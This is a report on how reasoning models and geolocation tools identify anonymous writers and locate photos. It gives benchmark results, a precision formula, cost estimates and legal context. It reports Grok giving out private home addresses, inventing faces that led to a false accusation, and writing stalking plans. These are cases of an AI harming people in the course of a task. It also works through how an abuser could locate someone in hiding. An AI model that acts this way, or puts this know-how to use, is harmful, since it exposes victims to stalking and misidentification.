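It is still an inference that the same mechanism is at work, because these experiments used factual questions. To identify who wrote an unsigned comment, a model instead has to connect the comment's style and content to a username. Repeating the filler experiment on the Reddit comments would be one way to check.

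Models may also get better at recall without thinking for longer. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't by default think in the way that best helps recall, probably because they are trained mainly on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Their recall improved when they were trained on it.

### Checking a proposed match

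A model matching profiles is given the evidence, so its reasoning involves more checking than remembering. Lermen and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 at low and high reasoning effort on their LinkedIn and film tests. The table shows recall.

| Test and required precision | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles, 90% | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| LinkedIn profiles, 98% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| LinkedIn profiles, 99% | 36.0% | 45.1% |
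| Film discussions, 90% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Film discussions, 98% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Film discussions, 99% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

In the LinkedIn test, GPT-5.2 only checked the account that a cheaper model had already chosen. More reasoning could therefore make it better at telling right choices from wrong ones, but couldn't help it find an account that the earlier stages had missed.

This matters most when errors must be rare. At 90% precision, the high-effort version found about 535 correct matches, which allows about 59 wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes do little harm. At 99%, the operator would have to raise the confidence threshold to exclude those same mistakes, and would lose many correct matches.

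Suppose the search for Ines's forum account turns up another nurse who rows and lives in the same town. In a quick check, the model might stop at those three shared details, but with more time it might notice that the other nurse qualified ten years earlier than Ines, and lower the score.

The nine-point gain at 99% precision is uncertain, though, because high effort reached only 33.0% in the pool-size test, below the 36.0% for low effort in the table.

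The film result at 90% precision is more reliable. High effort produced about 830 correct matches and low effort about 510, and both totals allow for dozens of errors, so they don't depend on a handful of cases. Extra thinking probably helped at 90% in this test because film tastes are weak evidence. Most proposed matches were doubtful, so even the 90% standard meant rejecting the great majority of them.

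Using more compute for checking doesn't always help. The tournament, with about 2,500 comparisons in each of 15 rounds, worked well on the split Reddit histories but lowered recall at 90% precision on the film matches from 8.7% to 3.6%. On the split histories, it had only a crude similarity score to improve on. But GPT-5.2 had already checked the film matches at high effort, and the tournament rankings, which came from the smaller GPT-5-mini, were worse than GPT-5.2's scores.

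### Giving a model tools for photos

Research on photos has focused more on tools than on thinking time. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent around existing models and compared each model with and without it. The agent first uses clues such as landmarks, text and architecture to estimate how hard a photo is to locate. It can then ask the model directly, reuse instructions that suited similar photos, crop the photo to useful details or run a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web. If the answer is incomplete or poorly supported, the agent tries another method.

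The researchers tested it on 1,000 photos, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and on the 500 DoxBench photos. They reported results by difficulty level. Combining the levels gives these shares of photos placed in the right city.

| Photos and model | Model alone | With GEO-Detective |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr, o3 | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Flickr, GPT-4o | 25.4% | 22.3% |
| DoxBench, o3 | 22.6% | 20.6% |
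| DoxBench, GPT-4o | 29.4% | 23.2% |
| DoxBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| DoxBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.8% | 16.8% |

Overall, the agent helped in only one of the six comparisons. Zhang and colleagues emphasize its gains on difficult photos, where o3's accuracy rose from 9.7% to 11.7%. But GPT-4o lost much more accuracy on the easy and moderate photos than it gained on the difficult ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting many clues can reduce accuracy when the clues conflict, as with a house in the United States that has British-style decorations.

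The agent mainly made o3 answer more often. On the Flickr photos, o3 responded "unknown" 233 times, down from 358, but it placed only 18 more photos in the right city. The share of its answers that named the right city therefore fell from 44% to 39%.

Most of the benefit from tools came from reverse image search. With that tool alone, o3 placed 304 of the Flickr photos in the right city, slightly more than the 301 with the full agent. Adding cropping to the search reduced the total to 269. (According to the paper's text, this combination raised o3's country accuracy on difficult photos to 40.4%, but the paper's table gives 32.1%, below the 35.5% for o3 alone.) Reverse search has an unfair advantage on Flickr photos because it may find the same picture online with a caption. It wouldn't have that advantage with a photo Ines had never posted.

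The DoxBench scores look too low. In the original DoxBench test, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7% of the photos within 1,850 feet, and an answer that close should usually name the right city. City names may have been graded too strictly. The comparison is still informative because both versions of each model were graded the same way.

Other experiments also give mixed results. In the GPT-5-mini test by Shi and colleagues, step-by-step instructions raised accuracy more than web search did. In the GeoGuessr championship rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher when it could not move around in Street View.

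A model may also need training before it uses tools well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVista*, trained a small open model to zoom in on photos and search the web. When they trained it only by rewarding correct answers, it wrote very short replies and seldom used the tools, so they showed it about 2,000 worked examples before the reward training. The resulting model roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 on most measures in GeoBench, the researchers' own test of 1,132 images (unrelated to the GeoBench built from GeoGuessr maps). It also scored far higher than rival open models that had the same zoom and search tools, so that lead reflects its training.

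There is little controlled evidence on current models. The GEO-Detective comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle conflicting clues better. None of these photo experiments varied thinking time alone, so they can't show whether the jump at maximum effort in the authorship test also happens with photos.

### Trying more than once

Extra attempts help if a model sometimes gets the answer right and the person using it can tell when. Over five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right user about 30% of the time in any one run and at least once for 36.8% of the comments, a gain of about six points from five times as many attempts.

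The gain comes from accounts that Fable 5.2 knew moderately well. It was right in all five runs on 93% of the comments from the accounts it knew best, so more runs could add little there. For accounts it rated 0, it was right in all five runs on only 0.4% of comments.

Extra runs help only if someone can pick out the right name, and the most common answer isn't always right. Another way to choose is to check the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues estimated by simulation that keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder questions. They checked those facts with a web search, which adds work.

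Reasoning models also did slightly better on DoxBench with three guesses than with one. Extra guesses are more useful for photos than for names, because a stalker with three possible addresses could visit all three.

### The cost of one more identification

The cost of one extra correct identification is the added cost per case divided by the gain in the success rate. If more thinking adds 10 cents per comment and raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, each extra correct identification costs a dollar. The studies rarely report what each setting costs, but their results show how many cases someone would have to run at the higher setting to get one more right.

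| Change | Gain | Cases per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 from low to max effort, accounts it knows a little | 35.8 points | 3 |
| LinkedIn matches from low to high effort, 99% precision | 9.1 points | 11 |
| Fable 5.2 from low to max effort, unfamiliar accounts | 8.0 points | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini with web search, photos within 1 km | 3.4 points | 29 |
| Film matches from low to high effort, 90% precision | 3.3 points | 30 |
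| o3 with GEO-Detective, right city on Flickr photos | 1.8 points | 56 |
| Opus 5.5 from low to max effort, unfamiliar accounts | 0.5 points | 200 |

The first two rows are the least certain, for the reasons given above.

In one photo experiment with a known cost, GPT-5-mini located 89 of 525 photos to within 1 km when given web search and step-by-step instructions, compared with 40 when asked directly. The full method cost less than 20 cents per photo, or at most $105 for the whole set. That works out to no more than about $2.14 for each of the 49 additional photos located.

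For agents that search the web, only the average cost is known. It works out to about $1.50 to $6 per correct name for the Hacker News users that Lermen and colleagues targeted. These prices would limit an attempt to unmask a whole forum but would hardly deter someone looking for one person.

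## Judging whether a named person is the right one

Suppose a system that scored 99% precision in a published test links Ines to an account on a nurses' forum. The chance that the link is right might be 99% or below 1%, depending on how likely she was to have an account there. Most tests don't account for that likelihood. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, for example, every person they searched for had an account in the pool.

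### People who have no match

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when some targets have no match. It uses three rates.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is recall, measured among people who have a match in the pool.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of those same people for whom the system picks a wrong one.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers people who have no match. It is the share for whom the system picks someone anyway, when it should abstain.

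If π is the share of targets who have a match, then

Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The top of the fraction counts correct matches and the bottom counts all matches. None of the three rates depends on π, so researchers can measure each once and then calculate precision for any π.

In a hypothetical case, a system searches for a million people. Its recall is 45%, and both of its false rates are 0.5%.

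| Share of people with a match | Correct matches | Wrong matches, right one in the pool | Wrong matches, right one not in the pool | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,500 | 50 | 4,950 | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45 | fewer than 1 | about 5,000 | 0.9% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. In the bottom row, though, almost none of the people it searches for have an account. It wrongly matches half a percent of those without one, and these false matches outnumber the correct matches by more than 100 to 1. A test in which everyone has a match can't reveal this problem, because the last term of the formula is then zero.

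This system reports the right match for 45% of people who have an account and a false match for 0.5% of people who don't, so a reported match multiplies the odds that someone has an account by about 90. If the odds for Ines were 1 to 99, they become 90 to 99, or slightly less than even. A manager who runs the whole staff list against the forum should start from low odds like these, but one who has heard Ines mention the forum can start much higher and should trust the same result more.

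### Raising the threshold

When few targets have a match, an operator can accept only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues tested this on the split Reddit histories, adding 5,000 users who had no second half in the pool. They left out the tournament stage because it compares targets with each other, so its results can't be recalculated for a different π. Recall at 90% precision fell as matches became rarer, then levelled off at about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that language models could still find some people in settings where almost nobody is identifiable.

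In the hypothetical search of a million people, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could name only one wrong person among the other 999,900, which is a false positive rate of about one in a million.

Nobody can measure a rate that low with 5,000 people. A single false match among them would correspond to about 200 in the million, far too many for 90% precision, so the 9% must come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 produced a false match. But a system that falsely matches one person in 1,700 might also, by luck, make no errors in 5,000. At that rate there would be about 600 wrong names for the nine right ones, and precision would be 1.5%. The 90% is therefore an extrapolation, though the experiment does show that the method's most confident matches are much better than its average ones.

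### How far to trust a stated confidence

Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100% whenever it named an author. The table covers the stories, research papers, Reddit comments and public peer reviews in their test.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Accuracy when confidence was 25% or more | Wrong with confidence of 80% or more (share of all answers) |
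|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 42.8% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 understates its confidence. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, compared with about 7% of the rest. An answer that Fable 5.2 gives with 30% confidence is therefore a serious lead, while the same confidence from DeepSeek means almost nothing.

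The last column shows wrong answers given with high confidence as a share of all answers, including the unsure ones. Fable 5.2's 0.3% is therefore not the chance that one of its highly confident names is wrong. If 5% of its answers were highly confident, 6% of those would be wrong. For DeepSeek, wrong answers with high confidence made up 5.1% of all answers, and right answers at any confidence made up 5.4%, so at most about half of its highly confident names were right.

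The 87% also depends on whose texts are in the sample. A writer the model has never come across is like a target with no match in the pool, since any name it gives will be wrong. Among texts by people who have published little, a smaller share of Fable 5.2's confident answers would probably be right.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments with two prompts. The short prompt asked only who wrote the text. The long one asked for observations and reasoning, and told the model to give its best answer even when unsure.

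| Texts and prompt | Names given | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, short prompt | 294 | 128 | 44% |
| Reviews, long prompt | 442 | 134 | 30% |
| Reddit, short prompt | 296 | 157 | 53% |
| Reddit, long prompt | 480 | 181 | 38% |

On the reviews, the long prompt produced 148 more names but only six more correct ones. Pressing a model for a name when it would otherwise give none will usually produce a wrong one.

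There is less evidence about models' confidence in locations, and most of it concerns older models. *TimeSpot* (2026), a benchmark that asks models where and when a photo was taken, reports expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average gap was 2.1 percentage points when it named the continent and 5.4 when it named the country. For GPT-4o mini, the gaps were 4.2 and 8.5. The models were generally overconfident. The results don't cover anything smaller than a country, and calibration may well be worse for streets.

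In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate their confidence in a location from 1 to 5. Some models were more accurate when they gave higher ratings, but the ratings were not reliable for comparing models. The authorship results show the same thing. Photos also call for caution at short range, because in Zhang and Wang's test, models that wrongly confirmed a suspected place were usually at least 80% confident.

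### Why a good explanation proves little

Suppose a model attributes Ines's forum account to another nurse who rows in the same town. Its explanation will mention nursing, rowing and the town, and all of it will be true. The model picked this person because those details fit, so listing them again adds no evidence.

Desai and colleagues' fact-check of explanations shows how common this could be. Nearly all the claims the four models made were true, but even the best model had named the right reviewer less than half the time. Fable 5.2 was not one of the four. Most of what the models wrote also couldn't be checked. Across 20,000 explanations they listed 107,645 observations, but these yielded only 8,448 claims about the outside world. The rest mainly described the review or speculated about the reviewer.

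Fable 5.2 named the right person more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it mentioned the review's format (which had a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy). An explanation that would fit thousands of writers suggests that the model is guessing.

### A stranger accused in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. People on X soon asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask from frames of a bystander's video. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that Grok did so and filled in part of the face. Several versions circulated, including one that showed the man smiling.

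The faces in the AI-enhanced images were fictional. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details. A picture can therefore look clear and still be useless for identifying anyone.

The image spread with a name attached. At least two men had that name, and neither had anything to do with the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota. He woke to find people attacking him on Facebook, and Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it believed it was facing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". Even a correct name would not have been enough, because someone would still have had to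 work out which person with that name was the right one.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to this. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* attributes the misidentification to the enhanced face. CP24's *AI enhanced images fuel confusion false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026) cites NPR and reports that the image contributed to it. But NPR's own article describes the origin of the name as unclear. There is no evidence that Grok or any other model supplied the name. Tuquero notes that the shop owner resembles the man in the fake images, which may have made the accusation more convincing.

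### Independent confirmation

Several news outlets published a different name for the agent, and the evidence for it did not depend on his face. Senior officials said a car had dragged the same agent in an earlier incident in June. According to Tuquero, the details Vice President JD Vance gave matched a federal court filing that named the officer. Few people could match such an unusual description, and the filing predated any search for the agent.

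Good confirmation of a model's answer also uses a detail that the model did not rely on when it chose the person and that few wrong candidates would fit. In the middle row of the invented case, the system made 4,500 correct matches and 5,000 wrong ones. If an investigator checks a new detail that fits all the right people and one in 50 of the wrong ones, 4,500 right and 100 wrong matches remain, and precision rises from 47% to 98%. In the bottom row, the same check leaves 45 right and 100 wrong, so most of the names are still wrong.

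Details that tend to occur together are weaker evidence than they seem. Another nurse may well work night shifts too, so learning that a candidate does adds little to the case that she owns Ines's account. Learning that she has a sister who moved to Canada would add much more, provided the model had not already used that detail.

It also helps to look for facts that don't fit the candidate, as Lermen and colleagues did when they rejected two of the scientists their agent had named. Finding no such facts doesn't confirm that the candidate is the right person.

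Asking the model again does not independently confirm a name, because it can give the same wrong name every time, as Fable 5.2 did with some of the Reddit comments. Asking a second model is only somewhat better, because models tend to recognize the same people. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the author of 56% of stories by writers whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, but under 1% of stories by other writers. Two models could therefore give the same well-known name when the real author is someone neither can identify.

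A check on a photo can use physical evidence instead of scenery. Zhang and Wang describe a 2018 method that estimates the sun's position from a single shadow and compares it with where the sun would have been at the claimed place and time. The method caught 91.5% of falsified photos, but it can't confirm a street address because the sun's position is almost the same across a whole town.

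## Use by stalkers, harassers and abusive partners

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public court record of a stalker using a reasoning model to identify or locate someone. Prosecutors have charged men with harassing people by sending fake images, and reporters have obtained private home addresses from a chatbot. The lack of such records is only weak evidence that stalkers don't use models this way. A victim may never learn how a stalker found their home, and police would have to search the stalker's chatbot history to find out.

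### A case from before reasoning models

In 2019 a man in Japan tracked down a pop singer from photos she had posted online. According to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol*, he enlarged the pictures until he could see scenery reflected in her eyes. He compared the scenery with Google Street View and found the railway station closest to her home. He followed her from the station after a concert and attacked her as she entered her apartment building. The Tokyo District Court sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

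The conviction is well established, and he did not contest the facts in court. The account of the reflections comes mainly from a Japanese newspaper's report of what he told police. Tokyo police would not discuss the details with the Associated Press (2019), though an official confirmed that this was the case behind the reports about a stalker and reflections in pupils.

The stalker could use the photos to trace the singer only as far as the station, but he knew what she looked like, so he could follow her the rest of the way. Some geolocation tests would count a guess with the right neighbourhood and the wrong street as a failure, but it would have been enough for him.

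He needed patience and a free mapping service. A model might have saved him time, though models did poorly on the reflection photos in DoxBench.

### Criminal charges that involve fake images

Recent charges involve AI in harassment rather than identification. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* describes a criminal complaint against a man accused of harassing three women he had dated. One woman's coworker received fake images of her, and the woman herself got calls that appeared to come from her bosses' phone numbers. The man allegedly found contact details and pictures of the women's mothers online, which takes only an ordinary search for someone who already knows the family.

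In another case, federal prosecutors charged a New York man with cyberstalking a college student in Georgia. OffSeq's *NY man charged after harassing college student with AI-generated nudes*, a short summary on a security site, lists fake profiles, fabricated racist messages and AI-generated nude images. The harassment allegedly continued after the student moved to another college. There is no sign that AI was also used to identify or locate the student.

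### Home addresses from a chatbot

The best evidence of a chatbot giving out private addresses comes from journalists. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré reports that the free web version of Grok gave accurate home addresses with almost no prompting. (Doxxing means publishing someone's address or other personal details, usually so others can harass them.) The test covered 33 people who were not public figures. Bitdefender's *Privacy concerns raised* gives the fullest count of what Grok returned: ten current home addresses, seven former ones and four workplaces.

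Grok gave a current home address for 30% of the people. The seven old addresses it gave are also dangerous, because an angry visitor would find whoever lives there now.

This test gave Grok each person's name, so it only had to do the last step, finding an address. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) links the problem to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. People-search websites have sold Americans' addresses for years, and an ordinary search would probably have turned up many of the same ones. To measure what Grok added, someone would have to look up the same 33 names on those sites and record how much time and money it took.

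The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies these disclosures as an AI incident, meaning that harm has already happened. The harm it refers to is the loss of privacy itself, and the entry does not identify anyone who was stalked as a result. It relies on press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

A few days before that test, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports posted a picture of his front lawn, and a user on X publicly asked Grok where it was. Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk* reports that Grok named the owner, gave a specific address and remarked on the manatee mailbox. A Street View image of that address appears to match the photo.

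Grok may not have worked out the location from the picture. The picture came from the owner's account, so Grok could have looked up where a well-known man lives and mentioned the mailbox afterwards. A better test would be to post a similar picture of an unknown person's lawn from an anonymous account.

### Camera glasses

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students published a video of I-XRAY, a system that identified strangers they met in public. Camera glasses sent video to a computer, and a commercial face-search engine found web pages with photos of the same face. A language model read those pages and picked a likely name. A people-search site then supplied details such as a home address. The students did not release the code.

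The face-search engine did the hardest part, and anyone with a phone photo could have used it without the glasses. A person could also have found the name by reading the web pages, but the language model found it fast enough to identify the stranger while they were still nearby.

A demonstration video shows that the steps can work together, but not how often they produce the wrong name. Face search can confuse people who look alike, and the later steps would then find the wrong person's real address.

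People can be identified this way even if they post nothing about themselves. If the clinic's website has a staff photo of Ines, someone who sees her on the ferry could find her name.

### The Cornell lawsuit

In September 2026 a former student, using the name Jane Doe, sued Cornell University and seven fraternity members, accusing the men of raping her in 2024. The men deny it, and prosecutors have not charged them. People online soon tried to identify her, and many of her supporters feared that AI would help those people succeed.

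People made the known attempts to name her. The Straits Times' *Women declare #IamJaneDoe in solidarity with Cornell University rape accuser* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a commentator who publicly challenged others to name her, then days later posted what he believed was her name and quickly deleted it. Reuters could not verify the name. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) describes online sleuths racing to identify both her and the men. Neither article mentions AI as a source of her name.

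Her lawyer told Wallack and colleagues that she had received death threats, and that armed police had confronted her at home after a false report. Whoever made the report evidently had her address, but nobody has publicly explained how they got it. People who knew her at college could have recognized her from the lawsuit without any technology.

In Hajela (2026), *'Jane Doe' solidarity posts flood social media after Cornell rape lawsuit*, a photographer says she posted "I am Jane Doe", partly to confuse AI models, and an AI system then wrongly stated that she was the woman who had sued Cornell. She says she got the statement removed. Hajela does not name the system.

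The system had probably taken her post literally. An ordinary search would have found the same post, but most people would have understood it as one of many messages of support. The photographer's experience is therefore evidence that AI can spread a wrong name, but it doesn't show whether a model could have found the right one.

### What changes for someone in hiding

Suppose Ines moved to the port town to get away from a violent partner. People-search sites may still list her old address, but her balcony photo shows the view from her new home. Her former partner could use a model to work out from the photo where she lives now, which he could not learn by searching for her name.

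One photo would probably not be enough. In the worldwide test by Shi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash placed about 26% of photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. If Ines posted five photos near her home and each had that chance independently, the model would have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.743⁵) of placing at least one that closely. The real figure is likely to be lower, because photos of the same street share clues, so the model would tend to misplace them together. Her former partner would also have to work out which guesses were close.

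He can do that more easily than a stranger. He will notice if one of the model's guesses is a town with a rowing club and an animal hospital. He may also know that Ines has always wanted to live by the sea, which lets him rule out most of the wrong guesses without travelling to check them.

He has similar advantages if he is looking for her new account. A stranger who searches a forum for Ines doesn't know whether she uses it. With the hypothetical system that finds 45% of account holders and makes false matches at a rate of 0.5%, precision was 47% when only one target in 100 had an account. If her former partner has good reason to think the chance is one in two, the same formula gives:

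(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.005) ≈ 98%

He also has years of her messages, which he can give a model to compare with posts on the forum. He can then read the matching account himself and see whether it mentions a sister in Canada.

A new account with only a few posts would still give him few clues, but the danger to Ines grows as she settles in and starts talking about her life again.

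Using a reasoning model for this takes little skill. The models that beat untrained people on DoxBench needed only one short question, whereas the man in Japan had to know what to look for in a photo and be willing to spend hours on it. Someone less patient might have given up, but would be less likely to with a chatbot.

### Stalkers who already know where to look

Many stalkers are current or former partners, who often have easier ways to find someone than a photo. A man who set up his former partner's phone may still be able to see where it is. He could also hide a tracker in her car, or ask a relative who doesn't know why she left. A tracker would give him her current location rather than where she was when a photo was taken, which a model may get wrong.

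For someone who has just left an abusive partner, checking phones, shared accounts and cars is probably more urgent than checking the backgrounds of old pictures. Photos and writing matter more once the abuser can no longer track the victim in those ways. By then the victim may have changed phones, moved and stopped talking to mutual friends, so photo geolocation may do the most harm to victims who have been most careful about everything else.

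Chatbots can also help stalkers who already have the information they need about their target. In a separate test by Futurism, Grok wrote detailed plans for stalking a former partner and for following a classmate around campus. It is not known whether anyone has acted on such a plan.

### What the law covers

The main US federal stalking law, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, covers stalking over the internet. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. They must also prove a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The conduct must either make the victim reasonably fear death or serious injury, or cause, attempt to cause or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress.

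This law applies whether or not the stalker's information was secret. If Ines's former partner keeps sending her pictures of her new front door, it is no defense that he found the door from a public photo. The law is much harder to use against someone who has only searched for the victim. If he asks a chatbot where the balcony is and does nothing else, Ines will not know, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove either the intent or the distress. A single post with her address is also difficult to prosecute, because the law requires a course of conduct.

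In October 2026 the judge in the Cornell case allowed the plaintiff to remain anonymous because of the notoriety of the allegations and widespread reports of malicious behaviour. According to ABC News' *Jane Doe in Cornell lawsuit to remain anonymous* (2026), the judge also warned that cyberstalking and threats across state lines can be federal crimes. The warning covered what people do with a name and did not extend to working out the name.

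Doxxing laws are patchier. Wallack and colleagues report that the US has no comprehensive national law against posting someone's personal information, though some states ban it when the poster intends to harass or harm. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 119, makes it a crime to publish details such as the home address or phone number of certain officials, jurors, witnesses and others in order to threaten or intimidate them, or to incite violence against them. As a veterinary nurse, Ines would not normally be covered. The law also doesn't protect names, so revealing who owns a pseudonymous account would not by itself break it, even if the owner were a juror.

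Laws against publishing also miss private questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for an address and reads the answer has published nothing.

Victims can sue, but the rules differ by state. Sanford notes in *Outfoxing Doxing* that a person who sues for intrusion on their privacy must prove anguish and suffering in Illinois but not in Georgia. A separate claim, for publication of private facts, generally fails if the facts were already public. If Ines's former partner reveals that she owns the forum account, he can point out that she wrote every post herself and that the clinic put her name on its website. She could answer that nobody had connected the two before, but US law offers little support for that argument. The 1989 Supreme Court decision on rap sheets recognized that gathering scattered public records can invade someone's privacy, but it concerned which files the government may withhold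 and gives her no claim against a private person who gathers such records.

The First Amendment limits what lawmakers can do about this. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, also decided in 1989, the Supreme Court overturned a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name. The Court reasoned that the newspaper had lawfully obtained the name from a police report and that the award did not serve a strong enough public interest.

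In Australia, it is a crime to publish anything that identifies a complainant in a sexual offence case without her consent or a court's permission (Delaney, 2026, *Jane Doe isn't her name. That's the point*). The law covers the identification itself, so it could apply even if someone pieced the name together from public posts, but it protects only these complainants.

Japan extended its stalking law to online harassment in 2016, after a man stabbed a singer whose complaints the police had at first dismissed, according to VICE. In 2019, the man who studied the reflections in his victim's photos could do this without sending her a message, so she would have had nothing to report.

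## Use by police, governments and employers

Unlike a stalker, who usually wants to find one person, an immigration agency, a police force or a large company may want to check thousands. It also has the money to buy address and location records in bulk and pay staff to check a model's answers. Police and prosecutors can also order a website to hand over the email address and connection records behind an account, which usually identify the owner more reliably than posts about their work and hobbies.

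An agency that uses a legal order to find out who owns an account has to decide which account to ask about first, and the website or the user can challenge the order. Someone who asks a model to identify the owner needs only the posts and a small budget.

### The price of 10,000 accounts

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for their web-searching agent, so running it on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. A human investigator who spent three hours on each account would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years.

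The number of accounts identified for the same money depends on whose accounts they are. The table estimates how many of 10,000 accounts would be identified at the success rates Lermen and colleagues found for each of the three groups they tested.

| Accounts similar to those of | Correct names | Wrong names | Search cost per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 6,690 | 740 | $1.50 to $6 |
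| Academics on Reddit | 5,200 | 2,000 | $1.90 to $7.70 |
| Software engineers on Reddit | 2,500 | 280 | $4 to $16 |

The two Reddit rows are based on only 25 and 36 people. The yield would probably be much lower for people who reveal less in their writing. Wen and Li named a person for 3.4% of Anthropic's interview transcripts, a rate that would produce 340 names from 10,000 transcripts.

The $10,000 to $40,000 also leaves out much of the work. Someone has to collect the posts, and websites may block bulk copying or charge for it. The names then have to be checked. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 7,430 names in the top row would take about 1,860 hours, nearly a year's work for one analyst, and could easily cost more than the search. An agency in a hurry might skip this step, which would harm the 740 people it wrongly named.

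### GeoSpy

GeoSpy, a tool from the Boston firm Graylark Technologies, estimates where someone took a photo from features such as soil, plants and architecture. Members of the public used it for months, and 404 Media's early 2025 article *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports that some asked for help stalking particular women. The founder, Daniel Heinen, pushed back against those requests, and Graylark closed public access after 404 Media contacted him.

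The two buyers known by name are the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). Internal emails cited in 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* show that both have bought access. An official in the LAPD's robbery and homicide division had asked about a single licence in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*. Graylark quoted $5,000 a year for 350 searches, 404 Media found. That is about $14 a search, more than 70 times what Shi and colleagues paid to locate a photo with a general model.

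Less is known about what the two agencies have done with the tool. Miami-Dade said early tests in a pilot were promising, and Glitchwire's *Graylark’s Raven Turns Pixels Into Actionable Intelligence for Law Enforcement* reports that officials there told staff to treat its answers as leads and corroborate them. There seems to be no public record of an arrest by either agency that depended on GeoSpy.

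The best success story comes from Graylark, which sells GeoSpy. Its *Catching a Fugitive in 20 Minutes* (2025) reports that a wanted man posted a photo of a car on Instagram, GeoSpy returned a street address within seconds, and police arrested him within 20 minutes. Graylark doesn't name the police department, and one success doesn't show how often the tool sends officers to the wrong house.

Graylark now calls the product Raven and sells it only to verified agencies and investigative teams. Glitchwire reports that the company claims accuracy of one to five metres in supported cities. An outside test like DoxBench, using new photos, would show whether that is true.

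Closing GeoSpy, a specialized system, to the public protects people less than it might seem to, because anyone can still show a photo to a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues found that two general models beat several specialized systems once the test was fair, though they did not test GeoSpy. Heinen, who has a commercial interest in the comparison, told Silverman (2025), in *AI-enabled geolocation*, that using a language model to locate photos is "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel".

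### Immigration enforcement in the United States

In 2025 Heinen shared a video of GeoSpy locating a photo in Los Angeles, to demonstrate how it could be used on undocumented immigrants. No public document shows that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, has bought GeoSpy. ICE uses language models and unmasks its critics, but no public evidence shows that it uses the models to unmask them.

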